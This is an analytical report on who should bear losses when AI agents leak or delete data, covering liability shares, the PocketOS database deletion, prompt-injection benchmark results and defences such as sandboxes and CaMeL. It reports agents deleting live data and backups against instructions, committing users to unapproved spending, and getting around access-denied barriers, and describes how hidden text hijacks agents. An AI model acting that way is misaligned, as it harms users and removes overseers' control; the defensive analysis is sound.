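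### How shares change behaviour

In an invented example, an agent has a 10% chance of causing a loss of 10,000 euros, so the expected loss is 1,000 euros. The model developer can cut the chance by four percentage points for 100 euros, and the deployer can cut it by another four for 150. Each precaution prevents 400 euros of expected loss, so both are worth buying. Together they cost 250 euros and leave an expected loss of 200, for a total of 450.

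A party that pays a share *s* of any loss saves *s* × 400 by taking its precaution. It will act only if

*s* × 400 > the cost of its precaution.

| Who pays for a loss | Developer saves (cost 100) | Deployer saves (cost 150) | Who acts | Precautions plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | 400 | 0 | Developer | 700 |
| Developer and deployer, half each | 200 | 200 | Both | 450 |
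| Developer, deployer and one other, a third each | 133 | 133 | Developer | 700 |

If only the developer is liable, the deployer does nothing. The developer could pay the deployer 150 euros to take its precaution, which would save the developer 400, but it would have to check that the deployer had done the work. If the two companies split liability equally, both take precautions without such a bargain. If liability is split into equal thirds, with the extra third falling on Ana or a component supplier, the deployer stops taking its precaution because it would spend 150 euros to save only 133. If whoever bears the extra third can't prevent any harm, adding that share has no other effect.

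The developer needs a share above 25% and the deployer one above 37.5%. A court could still put 30% on Ana if it gave the developer 30% and the deployer 40%. Splitting the remaining 70% equally would fail, because with a 35% share the deployer would save only 140 euros. No court has figures this good for a real agent, so equal shares are risky.

A duty of care depends less on getting the shares right. Suppose the developer has taken its precaution and the deployer hasn't. Under Hand's test, the deployer is careless because it could have spent 150 euros to reduce the expected loss by 400 euros. If carelessness makes it liable for any loss that follows, it can expect to pay 600 euros, so it will spend the 150. But once both companies have taken care, neither is liable, and the user bears the remaining 200 euros of expected loss.

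Under joint and several liability, which EU law already applies to manufacturers and to firms that mishandle data, the companies' incentives depend on how they divide the bill after one of them pays the user. If they always split it into thirds, the deployer still saves only 133 euros. If the company that paid can recover the full amount from one that skipped a worthwhile precaution, the deployer again faces 600 euros and takes the precaution. A careful company may still have to pay the whole bill if the careless one goes bankrupt. Partly for that reason, many American states now make some or all defendants pay only their own shares, so the victim bears a bankrupt company's share.

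### Yao's framework and the Davos agent

To divide responsibility by fault, a court needs a way to identify where things went wrong. In *Acting with AI*, Yiheng Yao of Stanford University proposes comparing the harmful step with what the user asked for.

Yao uses the term pure tool use for cases where a person controls every step, as with a search engine, and would apply the ordinary rules on defective products to them. In collaborative planning, either the person sets a goal and the agent works out how to reach it, or the agent gives advice and the person acts on it. Responsibility then depends mainly on who controlled the harmful choice and what they had been told. In autonomous drift, the agent pursues an aim that nobody gave it.

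The evidence comes from a timestamped log of instructions, tool calls and approvals. A court would check whether the user had set an overall goal and whether a chain of steps connected that goal to the harmful step. It would also check whether the harmful step was within the agent's permissions, and whether the agent had asked for confirmation before doing anything irreversible or legally binding.

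Yao tests this on a case the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman had asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about 31,000 dollars). Heyneman said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

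Yao classes this as collaborative planning because sponsorship is a recognisable way to get into Davos, even though Heyneman never approved it. The legal model is the independent contractor, whose client orders a result, leaves the method to the contractor, and is generally not liable for that method. Because the agent chose how to pursue Heyneman's goal, the companies behind it may have to answer for letting it make large commitments without a spending limit or a request for confirmation. Heyneman's share would grow if he had knowingly given the agent authority to spend.

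The result is different in Ana's case, because no chain of steps leads from "handle my mail" to sending a stranger her tax file. The stranger supplied a new aim that Ana had no chance to approve, which counts as drift under Yao's sorting rule. Yao compares drift to an employee's "frolic", the legal term for going off on private business, for which an employer isn't liable. Ana would bear no responsibility for the agent's conduct, and the developer would be strictly liable for a defective design. But if a court saw the deployer as the employer, the same doctrine would release the deployer too.

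The framework separates users from companies better than it separates companies from each other. Yao often groups the companies as "the developer or deployer." A log can show that Ana's model followed instructions in hidden text, but not how much of the blame belongs to the model's training and how much to the missing sandbox. Yao acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the framework against court outcomes. The framework's great practical advantage is that judges can examine recorded steps and product features without understanding how a neural network works inside.

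### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Responsibility for the PocketOS deletion is still hard to divide, even though the record of it is unusually clear. A Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 erased the company's live database with an access token from an unrelated file. Jer Crane, the company's founder, dates the deletion to Friday 24 April 2026 in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent tried to fix a credential problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. It did so with one command, which took nine seconds and also removed the backups.

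On Saturday morning, customers arrived at car rental firms that used PocketOS, and the firms had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's account, which agrees with Crane's about the command and the token. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the older interface that the agent used deleted volumes immediately. The token gave access to the whole account, though Crane had created it only to manage web addresses. Crane wrote that Railway offered no narrower kind. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but concedes that Railway hadn't made it obvious which one to choose.

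Railway also had off-site disaster backups. The data was back by Sunday. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that the restoration took half an hour once Railway's chief executive and Crane were in touch. Railway then added the 48-hour delay to the older interface.

| Party | What it could have done |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, model developer | Trained the model more reliably to stop and ask before an irreversible step |
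| Anysphere, maker of Cursor | Blocked the command, or kept the agent out of files unrelated to its task |
| Railway, cloud host | Delayed the deletion, made narrow tokens the obvious choice, stored ordinary backups separately |
| PocketOS, customer | Used a narrow token, kept it out of the agent's reach, kept a recent backup elsewhere |

Almost any of these precautions would have prevented or greatly reduced the disruption, so each of the four parties can truthfully blame the other three. A court would therefore have to compare how careless each party was, because asking who caused the loss would settle little. Railway had already built the delay and only had to extend it, so its omission is the hardest to excuse. Anysphere's position is also weak because, by Crane's account, its documentation advertised guardrails that could stop commands from destroying live systems.

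Crane also published the agent's "confession", in which it listed the safety rules it had broken. A model can write a plausible explanation without reliable access to what produced its earlier action, so the recorded command is much better evidence.

### Agents that call other firms' agents

At PocketOS, everyone at least knew which agent had acted. Suppose instead that Ana's agent sends her accounts to a bookkeeping agent from a second firm, which passes one page to a translation agent from a third. Nobody told the translation agent that the page was confidential, so it saves its work at a public web address, as it does with the brochures it usually handles. Ana's tax number is now online, although each agent did roughly what its maker intended.

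Anita Srinivasan, on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog, argues that current liability rules assume that a person authorised one particular agent and that the victim can identify its developer. In a chain like this, software chose the combination of agents while it was running, and Ana's deployer may not know that the translation agent took part. California's AB 316 doesn't settle which of the three should pay. A court could treat them as joint wrongdoers, but without a record of what passed between the agents, it would have no basis for dividing the fault.

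Srinivasan wants regulators to require a log entry each time one agent hands work to another, showing which agent acted, who built it, what instructions it received and what it produced. Each agent would also need a verifiable identity that links it to a developer, because a log is of little use if nobody can tell whose agent it describes. Srinivasan also wants legislators to specify how the companies divide the loss. One of Srinivasan's options is to presume that the developer of the orchestrating agent, which hands out the work, bears primary responsibility unless that developer proves otherwise.

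In this example, that developer is Ana's deployer. The presumption suits her because she has a contract with that company and may never have heard of the others. It also gives the deployer a reason to use only agents that keep records and accept a share of the risk. But the deployer's safest response may be to call no outside agents, which would favour large companies that can supply the whole chain themselves.

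### When nobody can prove the cause

American courts usually require a victim to prove that the defendant's carelessness more likely than not caused the loss. When several companies are careless, this rule can allow all of them to avoid liability. In the invented example with a 10% risk, suppose neither company takes its precaution and the loss occurs. The deployer's precaution would have cut the risk from 10% to 6%, so there is a 40% probability that it would have prevented the loss, and the same is true of the developer's precaution. A court that considered each company separately would find that neither probability exceeded 50%, and the user would get nothing. Each company would then have little reason to take care as long as the other didn't.

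One solution is loss-of-chance damages, which compensate the victim for the chance that the defendant took away. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), a late diagnosis had cut a cancer patient's chance of surviving five years from 39% to 25%. He would probably have died anyway, but the Washington Supreme Court let his family's claim proceed. In the example, this rule would make each company pay 40% of the loss, or 4,000 euros. Skipping a precaution would then add 400 euros to a company's expected damages, well above the cost of either precaution.

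Most American courts that accept this rule confine it to medical cases, and a California appeals court rejected it even in those cases in *Dumas v. Cooney* (1991). Doctors also have survival statistics, while nobody has comparable figures for AI agents.

California has an older solution that might help Ana more. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired toward a third man, and a pellet hit his eye. Nobody could tell who had fired it, so the court held both hunters liable unless one could prove that he hadn't done it. That reasoning fits two careless companies with poor logs better than it fits a long chain of agents, where most of the companies may have done nothing wrong.

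### What agents record, and the privacy cost

CoSAI recommends recording the agent's identity, every tool call with its details, messages between agents, human overrides and attempts to exceed limits. But only ten of the 30 agents in the index described earlier gave detailed traces. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies of accountability for language models, states that deployments routinely lack both a named accountable party and a traceable record of how the system produced an output.

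The technology for tracing fault is developing faster than any duty to use it, though some of the bills discussed later would require records. Srinivasan points to OpenTelemetry, an open project that has published a common format for tracing agents' actions, and to work on agent identity at NIST, the US standards agency. CoSAI published a paper on identity in April 2026, and Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* lists agent identities and the monitoring of actions among the company's priorities. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes a chain of records from the original data to the final effect, with one entry per handoff.

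A log detailed enough to prove Ana's case would contain her emails, parts of her tax file and letters from clients who never agreed to this. A thief who got into the log could take that data without having to trick the agent. CoSAI notes that session logs may themselves count as records under data protection rules, and wants platforms to let customers control how long the logs are kept.

A deployer can reduce this problem by recording less of the content. It could store the time, the command, the recipient and a digital fingerprint of the file, which would show that the tax file was sent without the deployer having to keep a copy. It could also keep fuller records on Ana's own computer, or encrypt them so that only she could open them. But deleting records quickly would hurt victims of identity fraud, who may not discover it until months later. Fingerprints alone also wouldn't reveal the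 hidden text in the email, and the agent might have deleted the email.

### Ana's shares

If a complete log shows that the invoice skill gave the agent the ability to delete, a court that divided responsibility according to how much control each party had might set shares like these, in euros.

| Party | Identity fraud, 5,000 | Folder, 5,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | 1,750 (35%) | 1,000 (20%) | 2,750 |
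| Deployer | 2,500 (50%) | 2,000 (40%) | 4,500 |
| Skill's author and marketplace | 0 | 500 (10%) | 500 |
| Ana | 750 (15%) | 1,500 (30%) | 2,250 |

The percentages are a judgement, and another court could reasonably choose different ones. The deployer pays most because it left out the sandbox and let one click remove every later check. The developer's share is larger for the fraud because a mail assistant must be able to send attachments, so preventing the leak depended more on the model's resistance to hidden text. Ana bears 15% for her blanket permission and another 15% of the loss of the folder for having no backup. Overall, the developer bears 27.5% and the deployer 45%. In the earlier invented example, shares of that size were enough for both to take their precautions.

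If the companies were jointly liable for their part, Ana could collect all 7,750 euros from the deployer, which would then have to pursue the others for their shares. If each party owed only its own share and nobody could make the skill's author or the marketplace pay, she would lose another 500. If the deployer had kept no usable log, Yao would let the court presume the worst against it. The deployer would then owe Ana the full 7,750, and to recover the developer's 2,750 it would have to prove without a usable log that the model was at fault.

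## Which party can prevent the harm

The percentages in Ana's case depended on a judgement about who could have stopped her agent. Developers now publish detailed results on how well their models resist prompt injection. There are fewer published measurements of the protections around the model, although some of these would work even if the model obeyed every hidden instruction it read.

### What the latest tests found

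Developers report their tests of a new model in a system card. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, both from September 2026, include results on the same benchmark. The security company Gray Swan built it from about 1,800 attacks that people had written for public contests, choosing ones that worked on several models. The attacks target agents that write code, use tools or operate a computer through its screen, and are meant to make the agents steal or destroy data, take over a system or move money. The chance that an attack succeeded within 15 attempts was 1.0% for Fable 5.1, 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The companies used slightly different sets of attacks and different safeguards, so the results for Fable and Astra are only roughly comparable.

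Another test ranks the two companies the other way round. In *FrontierBreach*, the security company PromptArmor hid attacks in long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and counted successes over five attempts. It found that 7.6% of attacks succeeded against Astra and 10.0% against Claude Fable 5.2, a later version, a difference well within the margin of error. Other models on the list differ far more, with 2.4% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 91.4% for xAI's Grok 4.5. Choosing a resistant model is therefore a precaution, and the deployer usually makes that choice. A deployer that rents one of the most vulnerable models can't put all the blame on the model's developer.

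Gray Swan's benchmark replays a fixed set of attacks, and Anthropic warns that a model can resist known attacks but still be vulnerable to new ones. Anthropic therefore also reports results from Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trains to improve on its failures. Gray Swan trained a new, stronger version on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. Against Fable 5.1, 56.87% of the attempts succeeded, and Shade got through at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios. This is more a stress test than a forecast of real attacks, because few criminals could rehearse on the exact task they meant to attack, and 200 attempts might get them noticed.

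All of those successful attacks were against an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A filter meant to stop Fable 5.1 from helping hackers had redirected about 64% of the requests to Opus 4.8, and Shade hijacked none of the 2,826 requests that Fable answered itself. A deployer that chose Fable for its resistance to prompt injection would have been relying partly on the older model. Only Anthropic can fix that, and it says it is working on how its filters interact.

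| Test | Setting | Source of the attacks | Attempts | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, Fable 5.1 | Coding, tools, computer use | Fixed set from contests | 1; up to 15 | 0.1%; 1.0% |
| Gray Swan, Astra | Coding, tools, computer use | Fixed set from contests | Up to 15 | 8.5% |
| PromptArmor, 22 models | Office tasks | Modelled on real attacks | 5 | 2.4% to 91.4% |
| Stronger Shade, Fable 5.1 | 40 coding scenarios | Attacker trained on the same scenarios | 200 each | 56.87% of attempts; 38 scenarios |
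| Shade, Fable 5.1 | 14 computer-use scenarios | Attacker trained on the same scenarios | 200 each | 0.07% of attempts; 2 scenarios |
| Anthropic's browser test, Fable 5.1 | 110 browser scenarios | Attacks developed against Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 each | 2.64% of attempts; 10 scenarios |

The Claude figures leave out Anthropic's special protections against prompt injection. Fable 5.1 looks weakest at computer use on the Gray Swan benchmark but weakest at coding against Shade, so a good score in one setting is little evidence of a good score in another.

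### Why a low rate can mislead

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 63%. Training that lowers the rate to 0.1% reduces this to about 10%, but an attacker can raise it to 63% again by making 1,000 attempts, and emails cost almost nothing to send. The same formula gives a yearly risk from a test score. If Ana receives ten malicious emails a year and each has a 0.1% chance of working, her risk is about 1% a year, as in the earlier invented example.

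An attacker's repeated attempts are not independent. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6, released by Anthropic in February 2026, operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts were independent, it would have passed 85% after ten. Almost all attacks evidently fail on some tasks, so an attacker who has already failed many times is likely to keep failing.

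The risk is worse for a deployer with many customers because its agents' failures are not independent. An email that fools one agent will probably fool others that run on the same model and harness, and Anthropic warns that an attacker can send the same message to a thousand inboxes. The small deployer in the earlier example could therefore face 50 claims at once.

With auto mode on, none of the 1,100 attempts in Anthropic's browser test succeeded against Fable 5.1, but the true success rate may not be zero. If the attempts were independent, a true rate of 0.27% would still produce no successes about one time in 20. At that rate, someone who tried 100 times would have a 24% chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers who could study auto mode itself might also do better, because the attacks in the test were developed against an older model.

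### How far training can go

*The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested published defences against attackers who could adapt to each one. The attackers defeated most of the defences, many of which had stopped nearly every attack in their developers' own tests.

Developers have since begun to train models against attackers that adapt. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker, trained through self-play, whose attacks OpenAI uses to train new models. In OpenAI's internal tests of hidden instructions, the share of attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra, so successful attacks became about 18 times rarer. On Gray Swan's benchmark, they became only about three times rarer. Gray Swan's result is probably the better guide, because the internal tests use the same kind of attacker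 that helped train the model.

Progress at computer use has been faster. In February, attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases. In a similar test seven months later, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in two of 14 scenarios. But a developer can't rely on adding more attacks to the training data. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports a study in which training on more attacks made agents easier to hijack. A large collection may contain the same attack many times, and a model that has learned to recognise that attack may be no better prepared for a new one.

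OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is unlikely ever to be fully solved. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre took a similar position that month. It compared prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a form that expects a name. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but a language model has no such separation between instructions and data. The centre therefore advises organisations to limit the damage a successful attack can do, and to avoid using a language model where they can't tolerate the remaining risk.

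Those positions affect both companies in Ana's case. If training cannot stop every attack, one successful email attack is weak evidence that the developer trained the model carelessly. It is much stronger evidence against a deployer whose product was safe only if the model never made a mistake, because the deployer could have read the same warnings.

### Protections outside the model

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list defences against an attacker who controls a web page or email that an agent reads. These defences include labels that show where text came from, lists of approved sources, filters, separation of outside content from instructions, and least privilege (giving the agent only the access its task needs). The deployer can apply almost all of them without retraining the model. *LLM in the Middle*, a review of 198 papers by Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025), matches each defence to a phase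 of development or operation, which gives a rough idea of who has to act.

Sandboxes work whether or not the model has been fooled. If the operating system blocks access to a folder, a hijacked agent can't delete it. A sandbox can also make an agent more pleasant to use, because the harness doesn't have to ask about every harmless command. Anthropic reported in 2025 that sandboxing had cut permission prompts in Claude Code by 84% in internal use. In *Prompt Injection Evals*, Mikhalev (2026) tested six models behind a single external boundary and reported that nothing left the company. This was one practitioner's test, but the reasoning behind it applies to any model.

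A sandbox still has to allow whatever access the task needs. One that covered Ana's disk would have saved her folder, but her tax file was in her mailbox, which the agent had to read and send from. Protecting that file would have required a rule about who could receive attachments.

**Least privilege** can supply that rule. *Progent*, a 2025 research system, checks each tool call against a written policy, such as one that allows payments only to known recipients. In AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, chat and travel tasks, it reduced the attack success rate from about 41% to about 2%. The policy has to fit the user's work. If Ana's agent could send attachments only to existing clients, most of her invoices would go out as before, but invoices to new clients would need her approval. The deployer has to build such a policy into the harness, and the user has to keep the recipient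 list up to date.

**Keeping untrusted text away from commands** goes further. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, describes a system called CaMeL that divides the work between two models. Suppose Ana asks her agent to send an invoice to the client who emailed this morning. One model sees only her request and writes a short program to find the email, extract the client's name, fetch the invoice and send it. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the name. Hidden text in the email can make the second model return the wrong name, but it can't add a step that deletes a folder. Separate software tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it against a policy before anything is sent.

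CaMeL completed 77% of the AgentDojo tasks with this protection, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent, and processed nearly three times as much text. It also can't handle a request from Ana like "do whatever my accountant asks in her last email", because no one can write the program before reading the email. Whether that loss matters depends on the customer, but a deployer could offer the protected version by default and explain what the unprotected version adds.

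**Avoiding a dangerous combination** requires less engineering. The programmer Simon Willison warned in 2025 that an agent is especially easy to exploit when it has private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", from the same year, advises giving an agent no more than two such powers in one session unless a person supervises it. Meta groups changing files or settings with outside communication. This improves on Willison's list because a stranger could make Ana's agent delete her photos without the agent sending anything back.

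The advice is sound, but a mail assistant normally has all three powers. The deployer could split it into one agent that reads new mail but can't send any, and another that writes to clients without seeing messages from strangers. Anything the first agent passes to the second would need checking, since it could contain the attack. Users can take a cruder version of this precaution by not connecting an agent that browses the web to their main mailbox, but only if somebody has told them why it matters.

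**Filters** inspect what the agent reads or what it is about to do. They are easier to add than a new design but less certain to work. Anthropic's "probes", which look for injected instructions in tool results, cut the stronger Shade's success rate against Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80% of attempts, but it still got through at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, down from 38. Auto mode adds a check on outgoing actions and did much better in the browser test. Anthropic runs the probes in many of its own products, but a company that builds its own harness around a rented model may not get the same protection.

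Component suppliers can also limit damage, and sometimes only they can, because a sandbox like Codex's doesn't cover added tools. The maker of a mail connector could let agents save drafts but not send them, or have the connector move deleted mail to the bin instead of erasing it. But the connector can't detect whether a request began with Ana or with a stranger, so its maker can only limit the worst outcome. Marketplace scanning addresses a different danger, malicious components.

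### Mistakes without an attacker

OpenAI also tested how often its agents cause harm when nobody is attacking them. The agents worked in realistic messaging, email, browsing and sales software, with ambiguous instructions, complicated permissions and easily confused items. Every task could be done safely. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, which is a written instruction on when the model should stop and ask the user.

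| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | Sol with policy | GPT-6 Astra | Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Private data sent out | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |

For destructive actions, adding a few written rules to the older model worked as well as training a better one. A deployer can write such rules in an afternoon, although they cause some interruptions for users. Data leaks were harder to prevent. Better training cut them by more than two-thirds, but the rules made no clear difference to Astra's leak rate. More than 4% of its runs still sent data where it shouldn't go. OpenAI designed the tasks to provoke errors, so ordinary users should see lower rates.

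Written rules can also drop out of a long conversation, as Summer Yue's instruction did, and these tests may not show that weakness. A deployer that wants a rule to hold every time should have the harness enforce it.

Another of OpenAI's tests resembles what happened at PocketOS, where the agent ran into a credential problem and went looking for another key. OpenAI recorded whether agents that met a barrier, such as an access-denied error, tried to get around it. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI had switched off its other safeguards. Even so, training has reduced this behavior but not eliminated it, so a company that leaves a powerful access token where an agent can find it risks the agent using it.

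Two incidents in July 2025 show why it matters where a safeguard is placed. In one, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a customer's live database despite instructions to leave it alone. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, which removed the opportunity for the error rather than relying on the model to follow instructions. In the other, a user of Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, asked it to move some files into a new folder. According to the user, the agent failed to create the folder, did not detect the failure, and moved the files anyway. Windows treated each move as a rename, so each file overwrote the one before. A sandbox would not have prevented the loss, because the agent had permission to work on those files, but a backup made before it started would have preserved them.

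Making deletions reversible is therefore the most useful single protection for files. The harness can copy files before the agent changes anything and keep the copy for a few days, which takes some storage. The copy has to be somewhere the agent can't reach, unlike PocketOS's ordinary backups. If the deployer doesn't provide this, the user's own backup protects the files nearly as well. A copy works equally well against mistakes and attacks, so nobody has to find out why the agent deleted the files before they can be restored.

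A leak can't be undone. Preventing one means limiting what the agent can read or whom it can write to, and those limits make the agent less useful. The table below therefore assigns the deployer the main role in preventing both kinds of harm, but shows a much greater loss of usefulness from preventing leaks.

### Who can prevent what

| Harm | Who is best placed to prevent it | Method and cost | Strength of evidence |
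|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text makes the agent leak a file | Deployer, then model developer | Limits on recipients or a CaMeL-style design, at the cost of some tasks and more computing; training, paid for once per model | Strong that each reduces attacks in tests; weak on how often users lose data |
| Hidden text makes the agent delete files | Deployer | Sandbox and reversible deletion; engineering and storage | Strong in principle, but with few direct measurements |
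| Agent deletes files by mistake | Deployer, with the user's backup as a second line | Copies kept out of the agent's reach; a backup cost 36 euros a year in the earlier example | Moderate: OpenAI's tests and several detailed incidents |
| Agent shares private data by mistake | Model developer and deployer | Training; limits on access and recipients, which make the agent less useful | Moderate: training helped in OpenAI's tests, but leaks continued |
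| Malicious component steals or destroys data | Marketplace before installation, deployer afterwards | Scanning; narrow permissions for each component | Moderate that scanning finds malware; weak on losses prevented |
| Sound component gives the agent too much power | Component supplier, then deployer | Draft-only sending, reversible deletion and narrow access tokens; usually cheap | Weak: mostly single incidents, such as the one at Railway |

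## Whether liability makes products safer

A deployer that could prevent deletions for a few euros a year may still not spend the money. Every proposal for shifting losses from users assumes that a company takes more care once it has to pay for them. There is no known American ruling on a leak or deletion by an AI agent, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere. The closest comparison is with banks, which have argued with customers for decades over whether a faulty system, a criminal or the customer was to blame for missing money.

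### Cash machines in America and Britain

In *Judd v. Citibank* (1980), a New York case, Dorothy Judd denied making several cash-machine withdrawals from her account, and Citibank insisted that she must have. The judge ruled for Judd because treating the bank's system as infallible would have left her with "an unmeetable burden of proof". A 1978 federal law also required banks to prove that a customer had authorised a withdrawal. The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson wrote in *Liability and Computer Security* (1994) that American banks had to refund a disputed withdrawal within 30 days unless they could show that the customer was attempting fraud.

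When customers complained, British banks told them that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative had robbed them. One bank had a policeman prosecuted for complaining about six withdrawals worth £460. It had not properly investigated his complaint, or any of the 150 to 200 other disputes it had open. A court convicted him, but he later won his appeal.

American banks had more to lose from fraud, but Anderson found in *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993) that British banks spent more on security. They bought special hardware that kept PINs secret even from their own programmers, while most American banks used ordinary software. Anderson concluded that British banks wanted the hardware mainly as evidence against customers. American banks had no such use for it, and most didn't think it would prevent enough fraud to justify the price. In high-crime cities they used cameras to settle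 disputes instead, and Anderson wrote that the duty to refund had helped to promote such technology.

The extra spending doesn't seem to have made British customers safer. *Information Security Economics* reports that British banks also suffered more fraud. In *Security Economics*, Anderson (2012) credits the economist Hal Varian with the explanation that protection from claims had made the banks careless. For example, a dishonest employee could steal from an account knowing that the bank would probably blame the customer.

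Anderson's explanation is plausible but unproven. He advised customers who were suing British banks, and these papers give no comparable fraud rates for the two countries. Still, his explanation suggests that security spending is a poor measure of safety. A deployer that can blame its users has reason to pay for consent screens that help it win disputes, whether or not they protect anyone.

Agents' terms of service also have a precedent in banking. In 2000, the security consultant Brian Gladman and his co-authors warned that some banks' online terms could make customers liable for payments they hadn't authorised, even though ordinary customers couldn't adequately protect themselves. Since 2009, British law has generally required banks to refund such payments.

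### Limits on card losses

American law limits a customer's liability for unauthorised credit-card use to 50 dollars. For debit cards, the limit is 50 dollars if the customer reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of noticing, and 500 dollars after that. A debit-card customer who doesn't report an unauthorised payment within 60 days of receiving the statement can lose everything the thief takes after those 60 days. Carelessness, such as writing the PIN on the card, doesn't raise these limits. The law gives customers a reason to report losses quickly, which they can easily do, and leaves most other precautions to the bank.

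These rules may not protect someone who gives an agent access to a card. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes a journalist who logged OpenAI's Operator agent into an online grocery account, where it spent $31.43 on eggs without the journalist's approval. If a customer lends a debit card to a friend who overspends, the law generally treats the payments as authorised until the customer tells the bank to stop them. It is unclear whether a court would treat an agent's payments the same way.

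### Britain's refund rule for scams

Since October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to refund most customers whom criminals trick into making a payment. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. The rule covers up to £85,000 per claim, lets firms deduct up to £100, and excludes customers who were grossly careless. Customers who are tricked this way resemble Ana more than Judd, because they approved the payment themselves, much as Ana clicked "always allow".

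Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), found that losses to scams over Britain's main instant-payment system were about 21% lower in the refund rule's first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Firms refunded 65% of all losses, up from 54%. For claims that met the rule's conditions, firms refunded 88% over the first 18 months, according to the PSR (2026). Prevention, claims handling and reporting cost firms an extra £44 million to £56 million a year.

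The rule applied to every firm from the same day, so Frontier Economics had no comparison group, and its best evidence comes from differences between firms. The five firms that had received the most scam money per pound of payments cut that rate by 52% to 94%. The five that had received the least cut it by at most 23%, and some didn't cut it at all. We would expect this pattern if the prospect of paying half the refunds made receiving firms act. But firms with unusually bad figures often improve anyway, and some may have been catching up with the others.

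One firm told Frontier Economics that its chief executive had led a review of fraud controls because of what refunds might cost. The firm added machine-learning checks and began holding risky payments, and its losses were about half what it had forecast. By contrast, most firms said the regulator's published fraud figures, which rank the largest banks, had done little to change their behaviour.

Some criminals probably changed their methods. Losses to scam payments abroad, which the rule doesn't cover, rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025. If the rule caused that entire rise, the net fall in losses would be only £34 million, less than firms spent to achieve it. Frontier Economics couldn't estimate how much of the rise was due to the rule. It also thinks scams would have become more common without the rule, which would make the benefit larger.

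Newer figures are less encouraging. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that losses to scams of this kind rose 22% in the first half of 2026, to £316 million. The PSR points out that UK Finance, the trade association that supplied the figures, counts a scam when the bank closes the claim. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months to report them, so part of the rise could come from scams that predate the rule, though this explanation will become less convincing if losses keep rising.

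### Do customers become careless or dishonest?

Compensation can make customers less careful, as in the earlier backup example. Economists call this moral hazard. The PSR has seen no sign that customers are significantly less cautious, and firms rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care. But firms told Frontier Economics that the standard of care was hard to apply, so the low rejection rate is weak evidence that customers were careful. Only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew about the rule, and those who didn't know about it had no reason to take more risks because of it. A guarantee that a deployer advertised to every customer might change behaviour more.

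Confirmed false claims made up only 0.5% of the value of British claims, although a few firms suspected more. In the early 1990s, Anderson put the cost of customers' false claims at about $15,000 a year for each American bank. PYMNTS's *False Claims Take a Bigger Share of Fraud Dollars* (2026) reported that false claims accounted for 4.5% of fraud losses in its survey, about double the share a year earlier. Agents could make false claims harder to detect. A bank can see how much money left an account, but a deployer can't easily tell whether a deleted folder held a year's work or a few old downloads.

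### Why agents may turn out differently

Banks can measure the losses they have to refund because each payment has an amount, a date, a sender and a recipient. Britain has about 35,000 scam payments a month, so a large bank can learn within weeks whether a new control works. An AI deployer with 1,000 users might go years without a serious leak and have little idea whether that was due to its precautions or to luck.

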